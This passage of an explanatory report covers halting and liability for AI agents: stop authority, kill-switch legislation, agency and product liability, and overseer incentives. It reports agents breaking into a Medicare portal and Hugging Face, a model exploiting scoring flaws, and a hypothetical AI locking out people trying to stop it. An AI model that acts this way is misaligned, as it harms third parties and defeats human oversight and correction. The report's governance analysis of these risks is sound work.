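| Decision makers (board, executives, department heads) | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access, and the process for escalating problems | The chief financial officer decides that the agent may pay suppliers |
| Product teams | Design, test, roll out and monitor the agent; teach people to use it | Engineers build the pause control and watch for faults |
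| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline protections, simulate attacks, respond to security incidents | Security staff test whether a false invoice can mislead the agent |
| Users | Follow the rules, attend training, report problems promptly | A purchasing assistant reports a duplicate payment |

None of the four groups has explicit power to halt the agent. IMDA advises companies to stop an agent's work and escalate to "a human supervisor" when, for example, the agent attempts unauthorized access. Serious alerts may require a pause until a reviewer assesses them, and a catastrophic malfunction may call for terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. But the supervisor isn't one of the four, so a company could assign every duty in the table and still have nobody with clear authority to stop the agent.

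One of IMDA's case studies comes closer to an answer. The accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A named "use case owner" is accountable for the application and for making sure people oversee it. A technology risk team, separate from the owner, advises on controls. Another team builds and monitors the agents, and subject experts approve each draft. Because the agents only write drafts, the example doesn't show how the firm would handle halting an agent in the middle of a payment run.

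IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, unusual or irreversible actions, and it counts making payments as irreversible. Applied literally, this would require a person to approve all 400 of the day's invoices. IMDA also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, and another case study shows how a person can approve a whole batch. In that case study, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorization that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. The invoice company's finance team could similarly authorize a day's payments up to a total calculated from the purchase orders that are due.

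If the approver can't be reached, IMDA advises denying the action by default. In its May revision, IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, and warns that staff may forget how to do a critical process by hand once an agent has taken it over. Halting the agent would then be more disruptive, and a company that fears the disruption will wait longer to do it.

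### What AI developers promise

The companies that build the most capable models have their own safety policies, but these mostly govern whether to develop or release a model. Perez examined three. Anthropic's policy considers three competitive situations and, in two of them, commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If a model reached OpenAI's critical threshold, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards. None of the three policies commits the company to being able to stop a model that is already running.

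Developers sometimes do more than their policies require. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and had frozen some training environments in April. It announced neither step at the time, so customers and regulators could not have known about them.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Companies that sign it agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. But they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable, and the code concerns the model's availability to everyone. It gives the invoice company no right to have its own agent stopped within the hour, so the company needs to secure that right in a contract.

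### Halts that governments order

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export-control law, which was not written for halting AI models, to restrict two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, 2026, the department cited national security in a letter suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

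Officials cited the demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called two days before the order for mandatory testing of such models by outside experts.

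Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The legal authority is more doubtful according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, because export controls cover the "release" of technology, and letting someone use a model may not release the technology inside it.

Governments can also stop a model by asking. OpenAI's agreements with the government were voluntary, but it delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest.

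The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a dedicated power to halt AI systems. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance.

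A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill had not become law by October.

The bill's definition of an incident is uneven. Unintended conduct counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But so does a "loss-of-control scenario", which requires only that the system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that deletes a small company's database. The bill also excludes events during structured testing. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu's office linked the bill to the Hugging Face intrusion, yet OpenAI's agents were undergoing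 a test when they broke out. To apply the bill to that intrusion, the government would have to argue that the test legally ended when the agents escaped. The draft is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

### Whether the state should have this power

Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The main reason not to leave the decision to the provider is that much of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose halting a model for a week costs its provider $50 million and its customers another $150 million, while an unstopped fault would do $5 billion of harm, of which the provider would pay $200 million. The halt is worthwhile for society if the probability of a fault exceeds 4 percent (200/5,000), but for the provider only if it exceeds 25 percent (50/200). Between those probabilities, a provider that considers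 only its own losses will keep running a model that should be halted.

Officials, like an internal risk team, can also be too quick to order a halt, because they suffer little if it proves needless. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the June order hurt security teams that used the models to defend against cyberattacks, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The Kill Switch Act would do little about this. The Secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability. But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, with no explicit duty to weigh the harm the halt itself could do. A Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have made developers consider the risk of such harm when shutting down a model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

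Opponents also doubt that a switch would work when it mattered most. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. In that case, an order to the developer would fail unless the developer, a cloud company or a utility could cut off the servers by a route the AI did not control. This is a better argument for covering those companies than for having no power at all. Perez proposes an emergency power over cloud companies and others that run the infrastructure. Neither the bill nor any law in force provides such a power.

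Officials may also have to rely on information from the company they are about to stop, because developers design the tests of their own models and interpret the results. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state gives the office that receives the reports the power to halt a model. In the case of the June order, the government had that power but disclosed little evidence for using it.

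Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports a similar concern from Rozenshtein, that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent standard for using it. Both criticisms support a narrower, written power more than no power at all, because the government can still improvise if no written power exists.

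Perez would require each order to give reasons, name the activity to be stopped, and say who may certify that the system can resume. The order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. The Kill Switch Act meets the demand for court review but sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for resuming. A company whose payments depend on the model would learn that the model had stopped, but not what had to happen before it could run again.

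## Who is legally answerable for an agent's actions

Laws that require a stop control apply before an AI agent does harm. The agent can't be held liable afterward, because software is not a legal person. It has no money and can't be sued or imprisoned. Courts therefore attribute its acts to a person or an organization, usually the company that deployed it. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* likewise advises chief legal officers that the organization is still responsible for the outcome when the system gets something wrong.

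Air Canada tested this position in a small case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

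In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Unlike the invoice agent, which moves money, the chatbot only gave information.

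A claimant who has lost money or suffered an injury has four main routes:

| Route | Who usually pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company whose agent made the deal | A purchasing agent orders paper that nobody wanted |
| Negligence | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | The company ignored warnings that its agent was emailing bank details to strangers |
| Vicarious liability | The employer, even if it was careful | A court treats the agent's mistake like a clerk's |
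| Product liability | The provider | An agent that controls a home's heating starts a fire |

### Contracts that agents make

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew of the deal or reviewed its terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. Under a 2024 model law from the UN's trade-law commission, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system to perform it, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

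These rules establish that software can make a deal for a company, but the company may still dispute a particular deal. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders $8,000 of paper, exceeding an internal limit of $5,000 that the supplier doesn't know about. With human representatives, the doctrine of apparent authority protects the supplier if the company's conduct gave the supplier reasonable grounds to believe the representative had authority. A year of paying for similar orders would probably be enough, and a court would likely reason the same way about software. But an order for $8 million of paper should have made the supplier check whether the agent had authority. The company can easily reduce this risk by telling its suppliers what the agent may order.

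Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the vending-machine agent at the *Wall Street Journal* also ordered live fish. A seller who received such an order in the ordinary way could reasonably expect payment. A customer who talks an agent into giving away a games console has a much weaker claim, because the customer has good reason to know the business never meant to agree.

What a party knew is harder to establish when programs trade with each other. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to sell the currency Ether at about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. Under Singapore law, that argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known of the mistake. Because a program can't have knowledge in the legal sense, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined the state of mind of the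 programmer who wrote it in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). The programmer had not set out to exploit a mistake, and Quoine lost. But the court relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. An AI agent may make a contract that no programmer foresaw, and it isn't clear whose knowledge would then count.

An agent may also need permission from someone other than its user. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent inside customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had let the agent log in, but Amazon objected, and the judge found that Amazon was likely to win its claim of unauthorized access. An appeals court suspended the order later that month.

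### Harm to people outside the contract

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. A company can be negligent in choosing an agent, configuring it or supervising it. American judges sometimes express the test as a formula, in which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < PL

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

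Suppose the invoice agent emails suppliers' bank details to the wrong people about once every two years, and each time fraudsters use them to steal $200,000 from the suppliers. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If a filter would prevent 80 percent of that loss for $30,000 a year, a company that declines to buy it is probably negligent. If the filter cost $90,000 a year, it would cost more than the $80,000 it saved, and the company could reasonably do without it. Courts seldom have figures this precise, and many restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

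Under negligence law, a victim recovers nothing if the company took reasonable care and the agent did harm anyway. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would extend this rule to software. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), would hold a corporation liable for an algorithm that it controls and seeks to benefit from.

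Vicarious liability makes an employer answerable for an employee's wrong, but software owes no duty of care, so strictly it commits no wrong for the employer to answer for. A court could get around this by comparing what the agent did with what a careful clerk would have done. The court would also have to decide when an agent has acted outside the course of its work. An employer usually isn't liable when a delivery driver takes the van on a private trip, but an agent has no private purposes. If it breaks into a supplier's website to fetch a missing invoice, it does so as part of its assigned task.

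Product liability falls on the provider, and the victim generally has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the provider was careless. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and they generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. So if a defect in the agent costs the invoice company $200,000, the company will have to rely on its contract with the provider, which probably caps damages. If the cap is one year's fees, say $60,000, the company bears the other $140,000. An injured outsider never agreed to that cap and can claim the full amount from whoever is liable.

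### Two statutes on AI and liability

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

AB 316 therefore stops a company from blaming its agent as a separate culprit, but the claimant still has to prove a case against the company. The invoice company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own when it emailed the bank details. It could still deny negligence by arguing that it had tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect the error.

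The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by making providers liable, for the harms it covers, for product defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. A provider remains responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the product, for example through updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability for it.

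The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the provider to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it may when the cause lies inside a model that nobody can fully explain, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the damage.

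But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The directive would therefore cover a homeowner whose heating agent starts a fire, but not a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on national law.

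### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case on a provider's liability for automated decisions concerns hiring. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes and frequently before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

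US discrimination law mostly binds employers, but its definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. The alleged agent here is Workday the company, not its software. In July 2024 the court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it the traditional work of advancing and rejecting candidates, which would make it their agent. The law firm Seyfarth writes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. The federal agency that enforces these laws supported the agent theory.

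The age claim has advanced the furthest. In May 2025 the court let Mobley represent other applicants aged forty or over who choose to join. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. Two federal appeals courts outside California had agreed with that reading. According to Maynard Nexsen's summary, the claim has nevertheless survived, along with claims about race, sex and disability. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and his request to represent a wider class was still pending that spring, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

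No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far establish only that a provider can be a defendant when customers hand it a decision they used to make. The rulings don't release the customers from liability. If the invoice company's hiring agent rejects nearly everyone over fifty, an applicant could sue the company, the provider or both.

### Whether the law of human agents fits software

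In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt draws on legal and economic studies of how people rely on agents who know more than they do, exercise discretion and may not be loyal. He uses this work to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. The usual remedies are to pay agents for good results, monitor their work and punish disloyalty. Kolt argues that these may all fail when an AI agent makes decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that no person can follow. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to make them visible to those who govern them and rules on who is liable for them.

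The obvious objection to using agency law for AI agents is that it concerns relationships between persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often follow, says that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent. A human agent agrees to act for someone, owes that person duties and can pay damages for breaking them. The invoice agent can do none of this, so imposing a duty of loyalty on it would give the company nobody to sue. The objection matters little to Kolt's argument, which mainly uses agency law to diagnose problems, but it is more serious for anyone who would apply the doctrines directly.

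Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin focus on how the law treats an AI agent's conduct rather than on what an agent is. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) starts from the many rules, in criminal law, copyright and defamation among others, that make liability depend on what someone intended or knew. Present AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so a company could escape liability under these rules by giving a job to software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind the software to them, so that nobody owes less care because they replaced a person with a program.

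This principle is sound, but it leaves open what reasonable care means for a system that makes different mistakes than people do. Suppose clerks get 3 percent of invoices wrong and the agent gets 2 percent wrong, but some of the agent's errors are ones no clerk would make, such as paying an invoice marked "sample". The agent is more careful than the clerks if judged by its error rate, but careless if judged by that payment. A court that considers only the payment will discourage companies from using a safer system, while one that considers only the error rate leaves the person harmed without compensation. Strict liability would avoid the choice by making the company pay whether or not the agent was careful.

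Other critics object to the human comparison itself. In comments to GovTech about the Hugging Face intrusion, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said that even the most sophisticated agent lies dormant until a person gives it an objective. Some experts warned that attributing too much to the AI could let companies avoid liability. Air Canada tried roughly that defense, and AB 316 now bars it in California. In *Mobley*, though, the language of agency extended liability to a provider that might otherwise have had none. The comparison with human agents helps identify the company that delegated the work, but it is misleading when it suggests that the software can take the blame.

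### Directors and officers

A company that pays for an agent's mistake may want to recover the money from the people who ran the company. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts hold directors to a duty of oversight called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, so an unpaid supplier can't use it.

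Plaintiffs rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith, not just a poor decision or an ineffective system. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people who had eaten contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Delaware's Supreme Court nonetheless let the suit proceed past an early challenge because the board allegedly had no committee and no regular process for overseeing food safety, the most important risk in its business.

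A Delaware court held in 2023, in a case about the former head of personnel at McDonald's, that officers have the same duty within their own areas. The chief financial officer of the invoice company would therefore have to act on red flags about payments and report serious ones upward. Someone else would be mainly responsible for a red flag about the hiring agent, though any officer should report one that is serious enough.

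One duplicate payment would not put these executives at legal risk. A board that let agents move most of the company's money, never discussed how to stop them, and ignored three internal reports of losses would be at much greater risk. The duty gives directors a reason to ask who can halt an agent and to record the answer, but they are liable under it only for extreme neglect.

### Britain's named senior managers

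British financial rules place more responsibility on individual managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers could avoid blame because responsibility was shared too widely to trace failures to them. The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager, whose responsibilities are set out in a written statement. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize the manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

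Regulators can fine an executive personally for poor oversight of technology, as happened at the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. TSB had relied on an outside company to build and run the platform, and Abarca had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that this supplier was ready.

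A manager whose agent runs on a provider's model is in a similar position. Under the British approach, the manager must check the provider's claim that the model works, but doesn't have to guarantee that it does. How much checking is enough for AI remains uncertain. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers.

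### Whether each agent should have one responsible person

Any company could borrow the British idea and name one person for each agent. A clerk who is worried about an agent then knows whom to call, and the named person can't assume that someone else has read the test results. When that person leaves, the company has to name someone else, which forces it to notice agents that nobody is looking after.

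Naming a person to answer for an agent doesn't work if that person lacks the power to control it. The accounts payable manager can't fairly answer for a payment limit that the risk team sets or a model that the provider replaces overnight, under the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority and authority should not exceed ability. Naming a junior employee would be worse, because the company would have somebody to blame but no better control over the agent. Researchers call this pattern a moral crumple zone.

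Naming one owner per agent also fails to cover harm that arises from how agents interact. The technology company that paid more in commission than it earned on some sales could have had a diligent owner for each of the four agents and still lost money. It needs someone to answer for the whole process from sale to commission. The British regime partly addresses this by assigning responsibility for areas of the business, so one manager can answer for several systems.

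The standard by which the company judges an agent's owner matters as much as who the owner is. Suppose an owner has ten agents, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a year despite every reasonable precaution. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An owner held responsible for every failure would face discipline about two years in five without having done anything wrong. An owner judged on whether they took reasonable precautions can meet the standard every year, and the company can check those precautions before anything fails.

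Naming one person works for internal accountability if that person is senior enough to get an agent changed or switched off, and is judged on whether they took reasonable care. It doesn't determine who compensates outsiders the agent harms, and the company is usually still liable to them.

### The risk of holding the power to halt

Someone with authority to halt an agent can be blamed for halting it needlessly or for failing to halt it, while a colleague without that authority wouldn't be blamed for either. If a clerk leaves a payment agent running and it loses $200,000, the company may ask why the clerk didn't halt it. The clerk may also have to explain halting the agent for no good reason if suppliers go unpaid as a result.

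The monitor described earlier would raise about 13 alarms in a year of 250 working days, and on average 12.5 of them would be false. Suppose each needless halt has a 2 percent chance of costing the overseer $20,000 through a lost bonus or job, and ignoring a real fault has a 10 percent chance of costing $100,000. The expected cost is then $400 for each needless halt and $10,000 for each real fault ignored.

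| What the overseer does | Expected personal cost per year |
|---|---|
| Halts at every alarm | 12.5 × $400 = $5,000 |
| Ignores every alarm | 0.475 × $10,000 = $4,750 |
| Declines the role | $0 |

An overseer who thinks only of these costs will ignore every alarm, even though halting the agent would be better for the company each time. A capable employee with other options will refuse the role without roughly $5,000 a year in extra pay, and the company may end up with someone who underestimates the risk.

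The legal risk is smaller than many employees fear, and a clerk has more reason to worry about dismissal. A supplier who goes unpaid because of a halt would normally sue the company, since its contract is with the company. Employers can sometimes sue their own staff for carelessness, as England's highest court confirmed in 1957 in *Lister v. Romford Ice*, but they seldom do. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

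Executives are more exposed. Delaware lets a company indemnify directors and officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company may cover an executive's legal expenses but not the damages, because those are owed to the company. Insurance can cover some of those damages. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority doesn't let a firm pay a manager's fine or insure against it, because the fine would then lose its effect on the manager.

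A blanket indemnity inside the invoice company would have the same fault. It would remove both costs in the table, leaving the overseer no personal reason to respond to an alarm. An indemnity only for halts would reduce the first row to zero and leave the second unchanged, so the overseer would halt at every alarm. That suits the invoice agent, because halting it does little harm, but it would be dangerous for the agent that cools a reactor.

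A better rule protects overseers, whether they halt the agent or let it continue, if they followed the written criteria or, where the criteria didn't cover the case, made an honest judgment on the available evidence. An overseer who ignores a criterion without a reason, or who halts payments to hurt a rival, would have no protection. The company should promise this protection in writing when it assigns the role.

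British payment law has a comparable arrangement. Since October 2024, banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been allowed to delay a customer's payment by up to four business days while they investigate, but they must cover any interest or charges the customer incurs as a result. The invoice company could likewise use a central budget, rather than the overseer's, to pay suppliers' late fees after a needless halt.

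### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. On June 19 it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

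OpenAI was both developer and operator, so there was no customer to share the blame. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorization, and apologized. Criminal responsibility was still hard to assign. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which is very difficult when the agent did something nobody had directed or foreseen. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

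This is the gap that Ayres and Balkin describe, and Australia is considering a remedy similar to theirs. A government review recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offense. It would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the software had intent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans a new regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Officials have yet to decide on the offense, and the legislation is due in 2027.

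Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because fines hardly affect such wealthy firms. His argument is stronger for executives who ignore known weaknesses than for those whose staff took reasonable precautions. A broadly defined crime for which executives are personally liable could recreate the overseer's dilemma at the top of the company and make them reluctant to be named as responsible for safety.

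The notification went badly at both ends. It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the Australian prime minister's office:

| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 54 days |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 days |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took until September 15 to confirm the weakness in its portal, and its staff treated the matter as a technical problem while ministers were informed slowly. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the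 timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognizing this kind of incident.

The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. If the deadline ran from when a company becomes aware of an incident, as it does in many data-breach laws, a three-day limit would have removed 26 of the 92 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, when OpenAI didn't yet know about the incident. Only better monitoring, or a duty to monitor, could have done that. The review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. Like protection for good-faith halts, this would make it less risky to act early, though it shouldn't cover liability for the harm itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later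 told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have alerted the government sooner, and promised immediate reporting in future, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

In ordinary business use, the developer, the operator and the victim are likely to be three different organizations. Suppose the invoice agent can't find an invoice and breaks into a supplier's website to get it. The supplier may notice an intruder but not know whose it is. The invoice company knows what the agent was supposed to do, and the provider may hold the records of what the model produced. Each could wait for another to speak first. The invoice company is best placed to notify the supplier, because it chose the task and has the supplier's contact details. Its contract with the provider should therefore require each to tell the other within hours of noticing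 such behavior, and its supplier list should include a security contact for each supplier so the warning doesn't go to a general inbox.

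## How shared responsibility leaves no one acting

When three organizations could each report a break-in by an agent, each may wait for another to do it. Colleagues in one company do this too, so the invoice company could give ten people a halt button and nobody might press it. It could also give the button to one clerk who has no realistic chance of noticing a fault, and then blame the clerk for missing it.

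People often describe four different failures with the phrase "nobody was responsible":

| Failure | What happens | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people contribute to a harm, and none of them did anything clearly wrong | Three sensible changes by three teams together make the agent overpay |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Several people could act, and each leaves it to the others | Four clerks see duplicate payments on a shared screen, and none pauses the agent |
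| Moral crumple zone | One person takes the blame for a system they could not really control | A clerk with 72 seconds per payment gets a warning for the one that slipped through |
| Approval without examination | Someone consents to an action without looking at it | A manager clicks "approve" on a $12,000 invoice that nobody has read |

Fixing one cause of inaction can create another. Naming a single overseer makes it clearer who is responsible for acting, but it also creates someone to blame. If the organization adds approvers to spread the blame, each of them has a reason to rely on the others.

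### Many contributors and no one at fault

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could have known or changed, and he rejected blaming everyone equally, because that treats the official who objected like the one who insisted.

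AI agents increase the number of parties involved in an action. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. Suppose an engineer, with the risk team's consent, widens the invoice agent's matching tolerance from 1 to 3 percent to clear a backlog. The purchasing department starts accepting scanned orders. The provider then replaces the model with one that reads scans slightly less well. Over six months the agent overpays suppliers by a total of $60,000, always by less than 3 percent, and none of the three changes would have caused the loss alone.

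All three parties escape blame under Thompson's two questions, perhaps rightly, since none of them could have foreseen the combination, but someone should have been looking for it. In later work, Thompson also argued for holding people responsible for how an organization is designed, including defects they fail to correct. At the invoice company, that duty fits the agent's owner, who can require every team to announce changes that affect the agent and can retest it after each one. The owner can't prevent the provider from replacing the model, but can insist on being told about it.

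### Many people able to act and no one acting

The fatal escalator accident near Boston happened at Davis station shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026. A 40-year-old man fell at the bottom of the moving steps, and his shirt caught in them and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was beside the people who passed him. About twelve people walked by before someone called the emergency number roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez adds that two of them pulled at the man briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

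The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested one explanation for this kind of inaction in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, then heard a recording of what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the recording cut off, compared with 62 percent of those who believed there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who believed there were four. Darley and Latané concluded that each student felt less of a duty to act when others could.

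Those percentages describe individual students, but the victim needs only one person to act. If five listeners each act independently with probability 0.31, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. For two listeners at 0.62, it is 86 percent. The victim would therefore have been about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one.

Later research is more favorable to bystanders. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the effect of other people's presence was weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?*, a 2020 paper by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

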